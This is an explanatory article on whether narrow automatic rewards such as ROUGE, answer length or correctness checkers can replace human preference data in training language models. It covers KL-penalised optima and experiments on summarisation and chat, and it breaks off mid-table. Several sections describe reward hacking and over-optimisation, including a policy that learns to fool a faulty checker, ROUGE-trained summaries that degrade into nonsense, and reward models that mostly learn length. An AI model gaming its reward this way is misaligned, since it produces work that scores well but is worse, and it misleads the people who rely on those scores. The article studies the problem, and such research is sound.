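# Can narrow automatic rewards replace human preference data in training language models?

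## The two kinds of reward and what each leaves open

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing. After this training, it can continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer questions well, so developers train it further. Usually they first have it imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy.

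In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that learns to predict people's overall judgements of answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems trained with RLHF. A narrow automatic reward instead measures one property of an answer without anyone having to judge it, such as how many words the answer shares with a reference text (a good answer kept for comparison), how long it is, or whether its final number is right. Such rewards cost far less than people's judgements. Experiments can test whether they can replace those judgements, but the answer also depends on what counts as replacing them and on a short piece of mathematics about the properties that a reward does not measure.

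### How RLHF works

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed a method of learning from human comparisons for goals that nobody could write down as a formula, such as getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer could reward the robot using a simple function of its sensor readings, but the robot would often maximise that function without doing what the programmer wanted. People can still recognise a good attempt, so the researchers showed them two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 such comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

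*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to language models, and the basic method has changed little since. After supervised fine-tuning, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person picks the best. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four answers at a time. They asked for a choice rather than a numerical score because people in early trials could not give consistent fine-grained scores.

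The choices then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number r(x, y). It learns from an assumption about how scores relate to choices, the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players:

P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. For each recorded choice, training lowers the loss

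−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training raises that answer's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues show in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

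Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy does not simply maximise r. It maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they agree exactly and grows as the policy moves away. The whole term is therefore known as the KL penalty, and the weight β sets how much moving away costs.

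The usual reason for the penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also interprets the penalty as an extra reward for text that is likely under the original model, and so fluent, plus a bonus for variety. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, one policy produced continuations beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily". A coding bug later reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Because the labellers' instructions ranked sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write only such text, in fluent English.

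Developers have mostly trained models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This algorithm samples answers from the model, raises the probability of those that score higher than a helper network predicted, and limits how much each update changes the model.

### Who computes the reward, and how much it measures

Calling a reward "automatic" confuses these two separate questions. During the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, no person scores the answers the policy learns from. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million sampled answers, and a network computed every reward. People made at most 60,000 comparisons, and 5,000 were enough for the style tasks. Christiano and colleagues had earlier noted that using a person directly as the reward function would be prohibitively expensive.

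A reward based on human judgments can still be narrow. In one of the style tasks, labellers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation, so they judged only one property. The reward in RLHF for assistants is broad because labellers are asked to pick the better answer, all things considered.

| Reward | What computes the score in training | How much it measures | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
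| Preference reward, people as judges | A reward model | Overall quality, as far as the judges noticed it | They compare answers |
| Preference reward, models as judges | A reward model | Overall quality, or an attribute such as harmlessness | They write the judge's instructions |
| Sentiment classifier | A classifier network | One property: how positive the text is | They wrote and rated the reviews it learned from |
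| Answer checker | A program | One property: whether the final answer is right | They supply the problems and the correct answers |

People appear in every row, so phrases like "without human feedback" should be used carefully. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "without human in the loop" for the sentiment classifier and presents it alongside RLHF. Both use the same KL penalty and training algorithm, and differ only in where the reward r comes from.

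The answer checker provides a verifiable reward, a narrow automatic reward that an answer earns when a program confirms that it is correct or meets a stated condition. Reinforcement learning with such rewards is called RLVR. Wang and colleagues regard these rewards as the stronger training signal where correctness is objective, as in mathematics and programming. RLVR commonly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so it needs no helper network. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the combination of RLVR and GRPO famous.

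The second row of the table needs a model judge, a language model that grades or compares answers in a person's place. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model produced the preference data for harmlessness and people supplied only a written rubric, a list of criteria to judge by. The result is still a preference reward, but it reflects the judging model's preferences rather than those of the human labellers used in RLHF.

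Two benchmarks that researchers often use to compare methods also rely on model judges. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and a strong model judge chooses between each answer and a baseline model's. Arena-Hard does the same with 500 harder prompts drawn from real users' conversations. Both report a win rate and have a known bias towards longer answers, so a policy can raise its score just by writing more. AlpacaEval later gained a length-controlled win rate to correct for this. An uncorrected score on either benchmark is weak evidence about quality when the training method also changes answer length.

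### Three meanings of "replace"

The claim that a metric can replace human preferences may mean that it picks the same winners as people do. Researchers can test this by scoring pairs of answers that people have already compared and measuring how often the higher score goes to the answer people chose. This agreement rate is easy to measure, but it means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. When Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose the best of four texts, two labellers picked the same one 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 25% for random picks. Even the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with one another only about 61% of the time.

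A good agreement rate on fixed pairs does not prove the stronger claim that training on the metric yields a model people like as much as one from RLHF. The pairs came from models that had never trained on the metric. A policy that does train on it starts to write different answers, and some of these may score well for reasons that never arose in the fixed pairs.

Ziegler and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind. They trained one policy directly on the score of a sentiment classifier and another on a reward model fitted to 5,000 human choices, then asked people which continuations were more positive and happy. The labellers preferred the policy based on human choices in 77% of contexts. The classifier was therefore a poor substitute for human data, even for a single property it was built to measure. However, it had learned from Amazon product reviews, which are very different from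 the passages of fiction used in the experiment. The judges also came from the same labelling company that had supplied the training data, a practice the researchers call perilous, since a policy can learn the quirks of a particular group of labellers. The result is probably better evidence about that classifier than about automatic rewards in general.

The hardest claim to support is that training on the metric does not harm unrewarded properties, meaning anything about an answer that people care about but the reward does not measure. A model that learns to solve more equations may also become ruder or wordier, and a test of equations will not detect the change. Asking people which model they prefer will catch some of these problems, but it will miss a false date if no reader checks it.

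People often conflate these claims when arguing about narrow rewards. Typically, someone measures agreement on fixed pairs and concludes that the metric is safe to train on, but that conclusion needs a different kind of evidence.

### What the formula implies for unrewarded properties

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and it shows what happens to properties outside the reward in the ideal case. For a single prompt, the policy maximises

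J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

and the policy with the highest value is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale.

The proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms of the solution gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Putting this in place of r in the objective leaves

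J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. (Rafailov and colleagues used the same rearrangement to build direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the policy on the human choices directly, with no separate reward model.)

Now compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. Z(x) cancels:

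π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, and the answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. This also holds for a reward with many levels, where the reference distribution is preserved within each level (*Potential emergence in LLM agents*, 2026).

An example shows how this affects a property that nobody rewards. Suppose a reference model answers a question in one of four ways, a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5. The probability of each correct answer is then multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39 before rescaling.

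| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 0.30 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Correct and rude | 0.10 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Wrong and polite | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Wrong and rude | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 |

Correct answers rise from 40% to 83%, as intended. Rude answers also rise, from 20% to about 24%, although the reward does not depend on rudeness. In the reference model, one in four correct answers was rude, compared with one in six wrong ones, so shifting weight towards correct answers makes rude answers more common. As β falls, the rude share approaches but cannot exceed 25%, its share among the correct answers. The rude share would have fallen if rudeness had been rarer among correct answers than among wrong ones, and stayed the same if the two had been unrelated.

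In the ideal case, a narrow reward does limited damage, and the properties it doesn't reward depend on the reference model. If the reference model has already had preference training, the new policy keeps the good behaviour it had learned from human judgements.

β is not a portable setting, however. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the share of correct answers in the optimal policy when the reward is 0 or 1. With A standing for the reference model's share of correct answers, it is

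A·e^(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A·e^(1/β) )

which gives the 83% above. To reach 90% from a reference model that is right half the time, β has to be about 0.45. From one that is right a tenth of the time it has to be about 0.23. Two experiments with the same β may therefore be pushing their policies by very different amounts.

The picture changes when some answer can fool the checker. Say that one answer in a thousand from the reference model contains an odd piece of formatting that trips a fault in the checker and earns 2 points instead of 0. (Take its probability from the wrong and polite answers.) The same formula then gives:

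| β | Truly correct | Fools the checker | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.4% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.5% | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 12% | 1.09 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 27% | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 98% | 1.98 |

The average score rises with each row of the table, but true correctness rises only at first and then collapses. The faulty answer starts out 400 times less likely than all the correct answers combined. Because it scores one point higher, its probability relative to theirs is multiplied by e^(1/β), which exceeds 400 once β falls below about 0.17.

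Reward hacking means scoring highly in a way that the reward's designers did not intend. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Researchers have measured this pattern in summarisation. The lower half of the table shows an idealised version of it, in which the penalty weakens instead of training continuing for longer.

The higher score matters because if the fault had earned the answer only 1 point, the same as an honest solution, the answer's odds against the correct ones would have stayed at 1 to 400, or about a quarter of a percent, however small β became. This is an argument for rewards of 0 or 1, since no answer can then outscore a correct one. But the argument holds only at the exact optimum with the penalty in place, and actual training departs from both conditions.

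Some developers drop the penalty because they consider it needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. With β = 0, every mixture of top-scoring answers has the same value. In the example with four answers, a policy that is always correct and rude scores 1, as does one that is always correct and polite, so the objective favours neither. Chance and the details of the algorithm determine which one training produces. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) stresses that this problem is separate from a badly specified reward. Even with perfect exploration, the best policy under plain reward maximisation puts all its probability on the top-scoring texts, so if there is only one such text, the model always writes it.

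Training with the penalty still only approximates the optimum, because nobody can list all possible answers to a prompt and reweight them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of the penalised objective. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the true optimum for their sentiment reward. They found a significant gap between it and the trained model after two million samples, though further training closed most of the gap.

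Dymetman points to a gap that longer training would not close. A network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution at all, while it can always learn to repeat a single correct answer. His demonstration uses sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, with a checker that accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The policy can look back only one symbol, so it cannot reproduce the reference model's odds among the nine. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. This is a toy, and Dymetman presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction. Still, other work finds the same tendency or argues for it:

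- Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent pattern in RLVR: accuracy on a single attempt improves while the chance of at least one success in many attempts gets worse, often along with the loss of skills the model had before.
- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to the maximisation of average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove.
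- *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds part of the cause in the optimum itself, which tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn the same. That fits the formula: if the reference model makes one correct solution a thousand times likelier than another, the optimal policy does too.

The formula therefore shows what a reward leaves unspecified, but it is a poor predictor of how training will affect those behaviors. A real network uses the same weights for correctness, tone and everything else, so an update that improves one can make the others better or worse, and only measurement can show which.

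All of this also applies to preference rewards, because the derivation holds for any r. Suppose the judges in the first example cannot check the answers and go by tone, so the reward model learns to give 1 for polite and 0 for rude. This reward does not measure correctness, just as the checker did not measure manners. With β at 0.5, rude answers drop from 20% to 3%, and correct answers slip from 40% to 38%.

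Christiano and colleagues saw a version of this in the video game Pong. In one test, a program made comparisons from the game's score, and the researchers trained the reward model only on those from the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal. Some of the resulting players avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

The summaries of Ziegler and colleagues are more telling because people judged them throughout. In their instructions, the researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The policy trained on the labellers' choices copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these extracts to summaries written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers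 checked 30 of each kind and found no unsupported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. But they had hoped for a different kind of summarising, and they suspected that some labellers had checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was true.

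## Word overlap as the reward for summaries

Researchers trained summarisers on an automatic score called ROUGE before they trained them on people's preferences. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. Preference data replaced it between 2017 and 2020, after people rated ROUGE-trained summaries poorly in several experiments. The same line of work measured how a reward learned from preferences fails when a model trains on it for too long.

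### How ROUGE scores a summary

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually report an F-score, which combines the fraction of the reference that the summary covers with the fraction of the summary that matches the reference.

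Suppose the reference is:

> The council closed the bridge on Monday. Engineers had found cracks in two supports.

and a system writes:

> The council closed two supports on Monday. Engineers had found the bridge in cracks.

Both texts contain the same 14 words, so the second scores 100% on ROUGE-1. It also scores 64% on ROUGE-L and 58% on ROUGE-2, although it is nonsense. "Officials shut a damaged crossing this week" is a vague but fair summary, and it scores zero on all three because it shares no words with the reference. Good summarisers in 2017 scored about 40% on ROUGE-1 and 16% on ROUGE-2 for news articles, well below the nonsense.

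### Training on ROUGE alone

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, compared three ways of training the same network on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each paired with a reference summary. The supervised version learned to imitate the references word by word. The second version started from the supervised one and then trained only on ROUGE-L. At each step the network wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the likeliest next word. If the sampled summary had the higher ROUGE-L score, training made it more likely, and if it had the lower score, less likely. The third version minimised a mixture of the two losses:

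L = γ · L_ROUGE + (1 − γ) · L_imitation

with γ at 0.9984. That looks like almost no imitation, but γ also corrects for the very different sizes of the two losses.

People then rated summaries of 100 test articles without knowing which system had written each one. Five people scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

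| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries. The most common fault was a string of broken sentences towards the end. One summary of a motor-racing story began well but ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised version's summary of the same story scored 41.58. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

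Readability predictably fell, since ROUGE does not measure it. The drop in relevance is a more serious problem for ROUGE as a reward, because word overlap with a good summary is supposed to indicate that a summary covers the important content.

The mixture scored highest on both ratings, so ROUGE was of some use alongside imitation. But the mixture's lead over plain imitation was only about 0.3 points on each rating, and Paulus and colleagues give no margin of error. The 2.6-point drop in readability from training on ROUGE alone is much firmer evidence. Nothing in the ROUGE-only objective kept the policy near the supervised model, whereas the imitation loss in the mixture did, much like the KL penalty in RLHF.

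### The first learned reward

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) helps explain why people trusted ROUGE even though bad text can easily score well on it. Averaged over many articles, ROUGE scores put whole systems in roughly the right order of quality. Reinforcement learning, however, needs a reward that gives the better of two summaries of the same article a higher score.

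Researchers compared ROUGE scores with human ratings of five summaries for each of 500 news articles. Every ROUGE variant had a correlation below 0.31 with the ratings. The researchers called a summary good if its average rating was high and it ranked in the top two for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries classed as good by ROUGE met that standard. BLEU, a related overlap score from machine translation that later did well as a reward for following instructions, was hardly better on these summaries.

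Böhm and colleagues then trained a small network on the same 2,500 ratings, with the same kind of pairwise loss as RLHF. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with the human ratings, and it needed no reference text. They used it to train an existing summariser that selects sentences from an article and rephrases them, then compared the result with the original version, trained on ROUGE-L. The ROUGE version scored higher on ROUGE-1, 40.9 against 39.2. But when three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles, the ROUGE version averaged 1.75 out of 3 and the learned-reward version 2.20. The learned-reward version got the higher rating on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version on 15%. The test was small, though the difference was statistically significant.

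Other narrow rewards had done no better by then. Böhm and colleagues describe an earlier system whose reward favoured summaries that contained the answers to fill-in-the-blank questions about the reference. People could answer the questions after reading its summaries, but they did not rate those summaries above a supervised system's.

### Preference data at scale

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used the posters' own short summaries as reference texts and kept only posts whose summary was 24 to 48 tokens long, to limit the effect of length. They trained reward models on the comparisons and then trained policies with PPO and a KL penalty.

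They also tried to fix the labelling problems that Ziegler and colleagues had reported. They trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked agreement throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a test set, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The heavy copying that Ziegler's labellers had encouraged did not recur. The larger feedback-trained model copied 46% of its text from the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model of the same size, as measured by shared word pairs.

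People preferred the summaries of the feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. The feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which people tend to favour. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from the two systems being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal lengths. This correction lowered the preference for the feedback-trained models by about 5 percentage points. People still preferred the summaries of the larger one, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

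These figures are not evidence against ROUGE, because the rival models were trained by imitation and none was trained with ROUGE as the reward. The comparison with imitation is also somewhat uneven. Labellers spent thousands of paid hours comparing summaries, but the researchers could not afford to have them write an equivalent set of high-quality summaries for the supervised models to imitate. Some of the gain may therefore come from careful human work in general rather than from the use of comparisons.

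### ROUGE against the reward models

Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE directly with a method called best-of-N. The supervised 1.3B model writes N summaries of a post, and a metric scores them. Labellers then compare the highest-scoring summary with the reference summary. The method involves no training, and raising N selects more strongly for a high score. Since each metric is applied to the same samples from the same model, any difference in quality must come from the metric.

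The researchers tested values of N up to 2,048. With ROUGE as the metric, quality peaked at a smaller N and a substantially lower level than with any of their reward models, then fell much faster. ROUGE did worse despite a considerable advantage, since it compares each candidate with the poster's own summary, which the reward models don't have as input when they score.

Best-of-N only approximates reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar quality at the same average reward for their reward models, but they did not run PPO on ROUGE. The best evidence on reinforcement learning with ROUGE therefore still comes from the much older network of Paulus and colleagues.

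They also measured agreement rates on pairs of summaries written by the same model:

| Agrees with a labeller's choice | Supervised, 1.3B | Supervised, 6.7B | Feedback-trained, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second labeller | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| Reward model, 6.7B | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| Reward model, 1.3B | 66% | 68% | 57% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Picking the longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |

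ROUGE predicted which summary people preferred somewhat better than chance when the summaries came from the supervised models, but no better than chance when they came from the feedback-trained model. For the feedback-trained model's summaries, picking the longer one would have matched people's choices more often than ROUGE did. A metric can therefore be somewhat useful while models are weak and then stop tracking quality once they improve.

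The fall is partly because pairs from the better model were harder to judge. The labellers' agreement with each other also dropped by about ten points (with a margin of error of six points on the last figure). But the larger reward model still agreed with labellers about as often as a second labeller did, while ROUGE did no better than chance. A plausible reason is that weak models often miss the subject of a post altogether, which lowers the word overlap, while summaries from better models tend to differ in emphasis or a detail. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in existing summaries, which hardly changes the word overlap, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

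The reference summaries were also flawed, so a policy that matched them perfectly would have repeated their faults. For the CNN and Daily Mail articles, labellers rated the references 5.54 out of 7 on average and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Length explained part of that gap, but the researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, apparently written for readers who had already seen the headline.

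### Over-optimising the learned reward

The reward models also failed when policies were optimised too heavily against them. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. The summaries improved with light optimisation, but with more they got worse while the reward model predicted improvement, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Summaries from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 were long, poor and full of quirks, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post. The final policies behind the main results had KL divergences of 14 and 18.

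Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve in detail. Doing so with people would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, as the judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised policies against the small models and watched the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

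best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The first term is the benefit of optimisation and the second is the cost of over-optimisation. For best-of-n, setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

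Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the downturn to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which the patterns it learned no longer hold. Ordinary noise in the learned reward cannot explain the downturn. If the reward were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, half of every extra point of reward would, on average, be real improvement, so quality would rise more slowly than the reward but never fall.

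Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could train on them for longer before quality fell. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, so its effect was the same as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

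The gold model is also a limitation. The experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between the large one and what people want, so real over-optimisation could be worse.

Later work has mostly extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Some had hoped these methods would avoid the problem because they have no separate reward model to exploit. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

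Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

Aouad and colleagues derived the rule from a simplified model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. When they tested it with a 70B gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If the rule holds more widely, preference data has steeply diminishing returns. Ignoring constants, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 12%, and the safe distance from the reference model would grow just as slowly. Aouad and colleagues also cite work in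 which combining several reward models, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, reduced over-optimisation.

Unlike ROUGE, a learned reward can be corrected by training it on people's judgements of the policy's new answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. Stiennon and colleagues had already done something similar, training their final reward models on data that included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained on an earlier reward model. This probably helps to explain why the larger of these reward models still agreed with labellers on the feedback-trained model's summaries when ROUGE no longer did.

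## Length as the reward for helpful answers

Models usually write longer answers after RLHF than before it. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments, length explained about a third of the feedback-trained model's advantage. The share can be much larger in chat and question answering, where answers can be several paragraphs long. Researchers have therefore tried using length as the reward, first alone and then as part of a longer formula.

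### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets, using PPO with a KL penalty. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, Stack Exchange users' votes determined which of two technical answers counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers under different instructions, one of which asked for unhelpful text, so nobody had to compare the two.

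Training raised the reward and lengthened the answers in all three settings. To estimate how much of the rise in reward was not due to length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Answers in the same bin have similar lengths, so length explains almost none of the rise within a bin. The researchers then averaged these rises, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and divided the result by the total rise in reward.

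| Preference data | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is rough because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bins. A run with three times the KL penalty kept the answers to 120 tokens and raised the figure to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack's answers were already close to the length limit before training, which probably explains why length mattered less there.

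### Training on length alone

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of 0.64, one of 156 gets 1, and one of 312 gets 0, the same as an empty answer.

Model judges, built from several OpenAI models to imitate human annotators, compared each policy's answers to 500 questions with those of the supervised model it had started from. These are the win rates:

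| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO on length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO on length, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward matched the learned reward in every setting. A preference for longer answers among the judges can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length did better than the longest of eight supervised answers, even though its answers were shorter on average (118 tokens versus 141). The same happened on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy reaches the target length by adding detail. The results without the penalty fit this explanation on RLCD and, less clearly, on WebGPT.

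No people judged these answers, so the experiment can't establish that people would like the length-trained policies equally well. It does show that, by this measure, these particular reward models did very little better than a formula based only on the answer's length.

### Why reward models learn length

The preferences only mildly favour longer answers. The longer answer won 56% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores had an average correlation with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

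Singhal and colleagues traced the difference to how the reward models learned. Over several passes through the data, they recorded how far each model scored the preferred answer above the other. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The pairs it got confidently right were mostly ones where people preferred the longer answer, and the pairs it got confidently wrong were overwhelmingly ones where they preferred the shorter answer. Length is easy to learn, and it dominated the score when the model learned no better feature. The scores of a reward model trained for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because refusals are both short and harmless.

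The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding a length penalty to the learned reward stopped PPO from improving the reward in two of the three settings. Balancing the preference data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with those from standard PPO. On WebGPT, it left the reward model with 53% accuracy, barely better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly reduced the correlation between reward and length.

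### A longer formula

Matching a weak reward model is a low bar. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, looked for a formula that could reproduce the effect of a strong one. They used four measurements:

- Length: LI = words in the answer / 100
- Repetition: RP = distinct three-word sequences / all three-word sequences
- Relevance: QR = M(question) · M(answer)
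- Closeness to a reference text: AR = M(reference) · M(answer)

M is Contriever, a search network that turns a text into a list of numbers. The product of two lists is high when the texts concern similar things. The full reward depends on the type of question:

open question: LI × RP × QR

closed question: RP × F(AR)

An open question, such as "How can I make a good first impression?", allows many different answers. A closed question, such as "How many films are in the series?", requires a particular answer, so its reward depends on closeness to the reference text instead of length. F stretches the closeness scores to the same range as the length scores, so a short answer that closely matches the reference can score as high as a long answer to an open question.

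Here is the formula applied to four answers to the open question, with invented relevance scores:

| Answer | LI | RP | QR | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words on the subject | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
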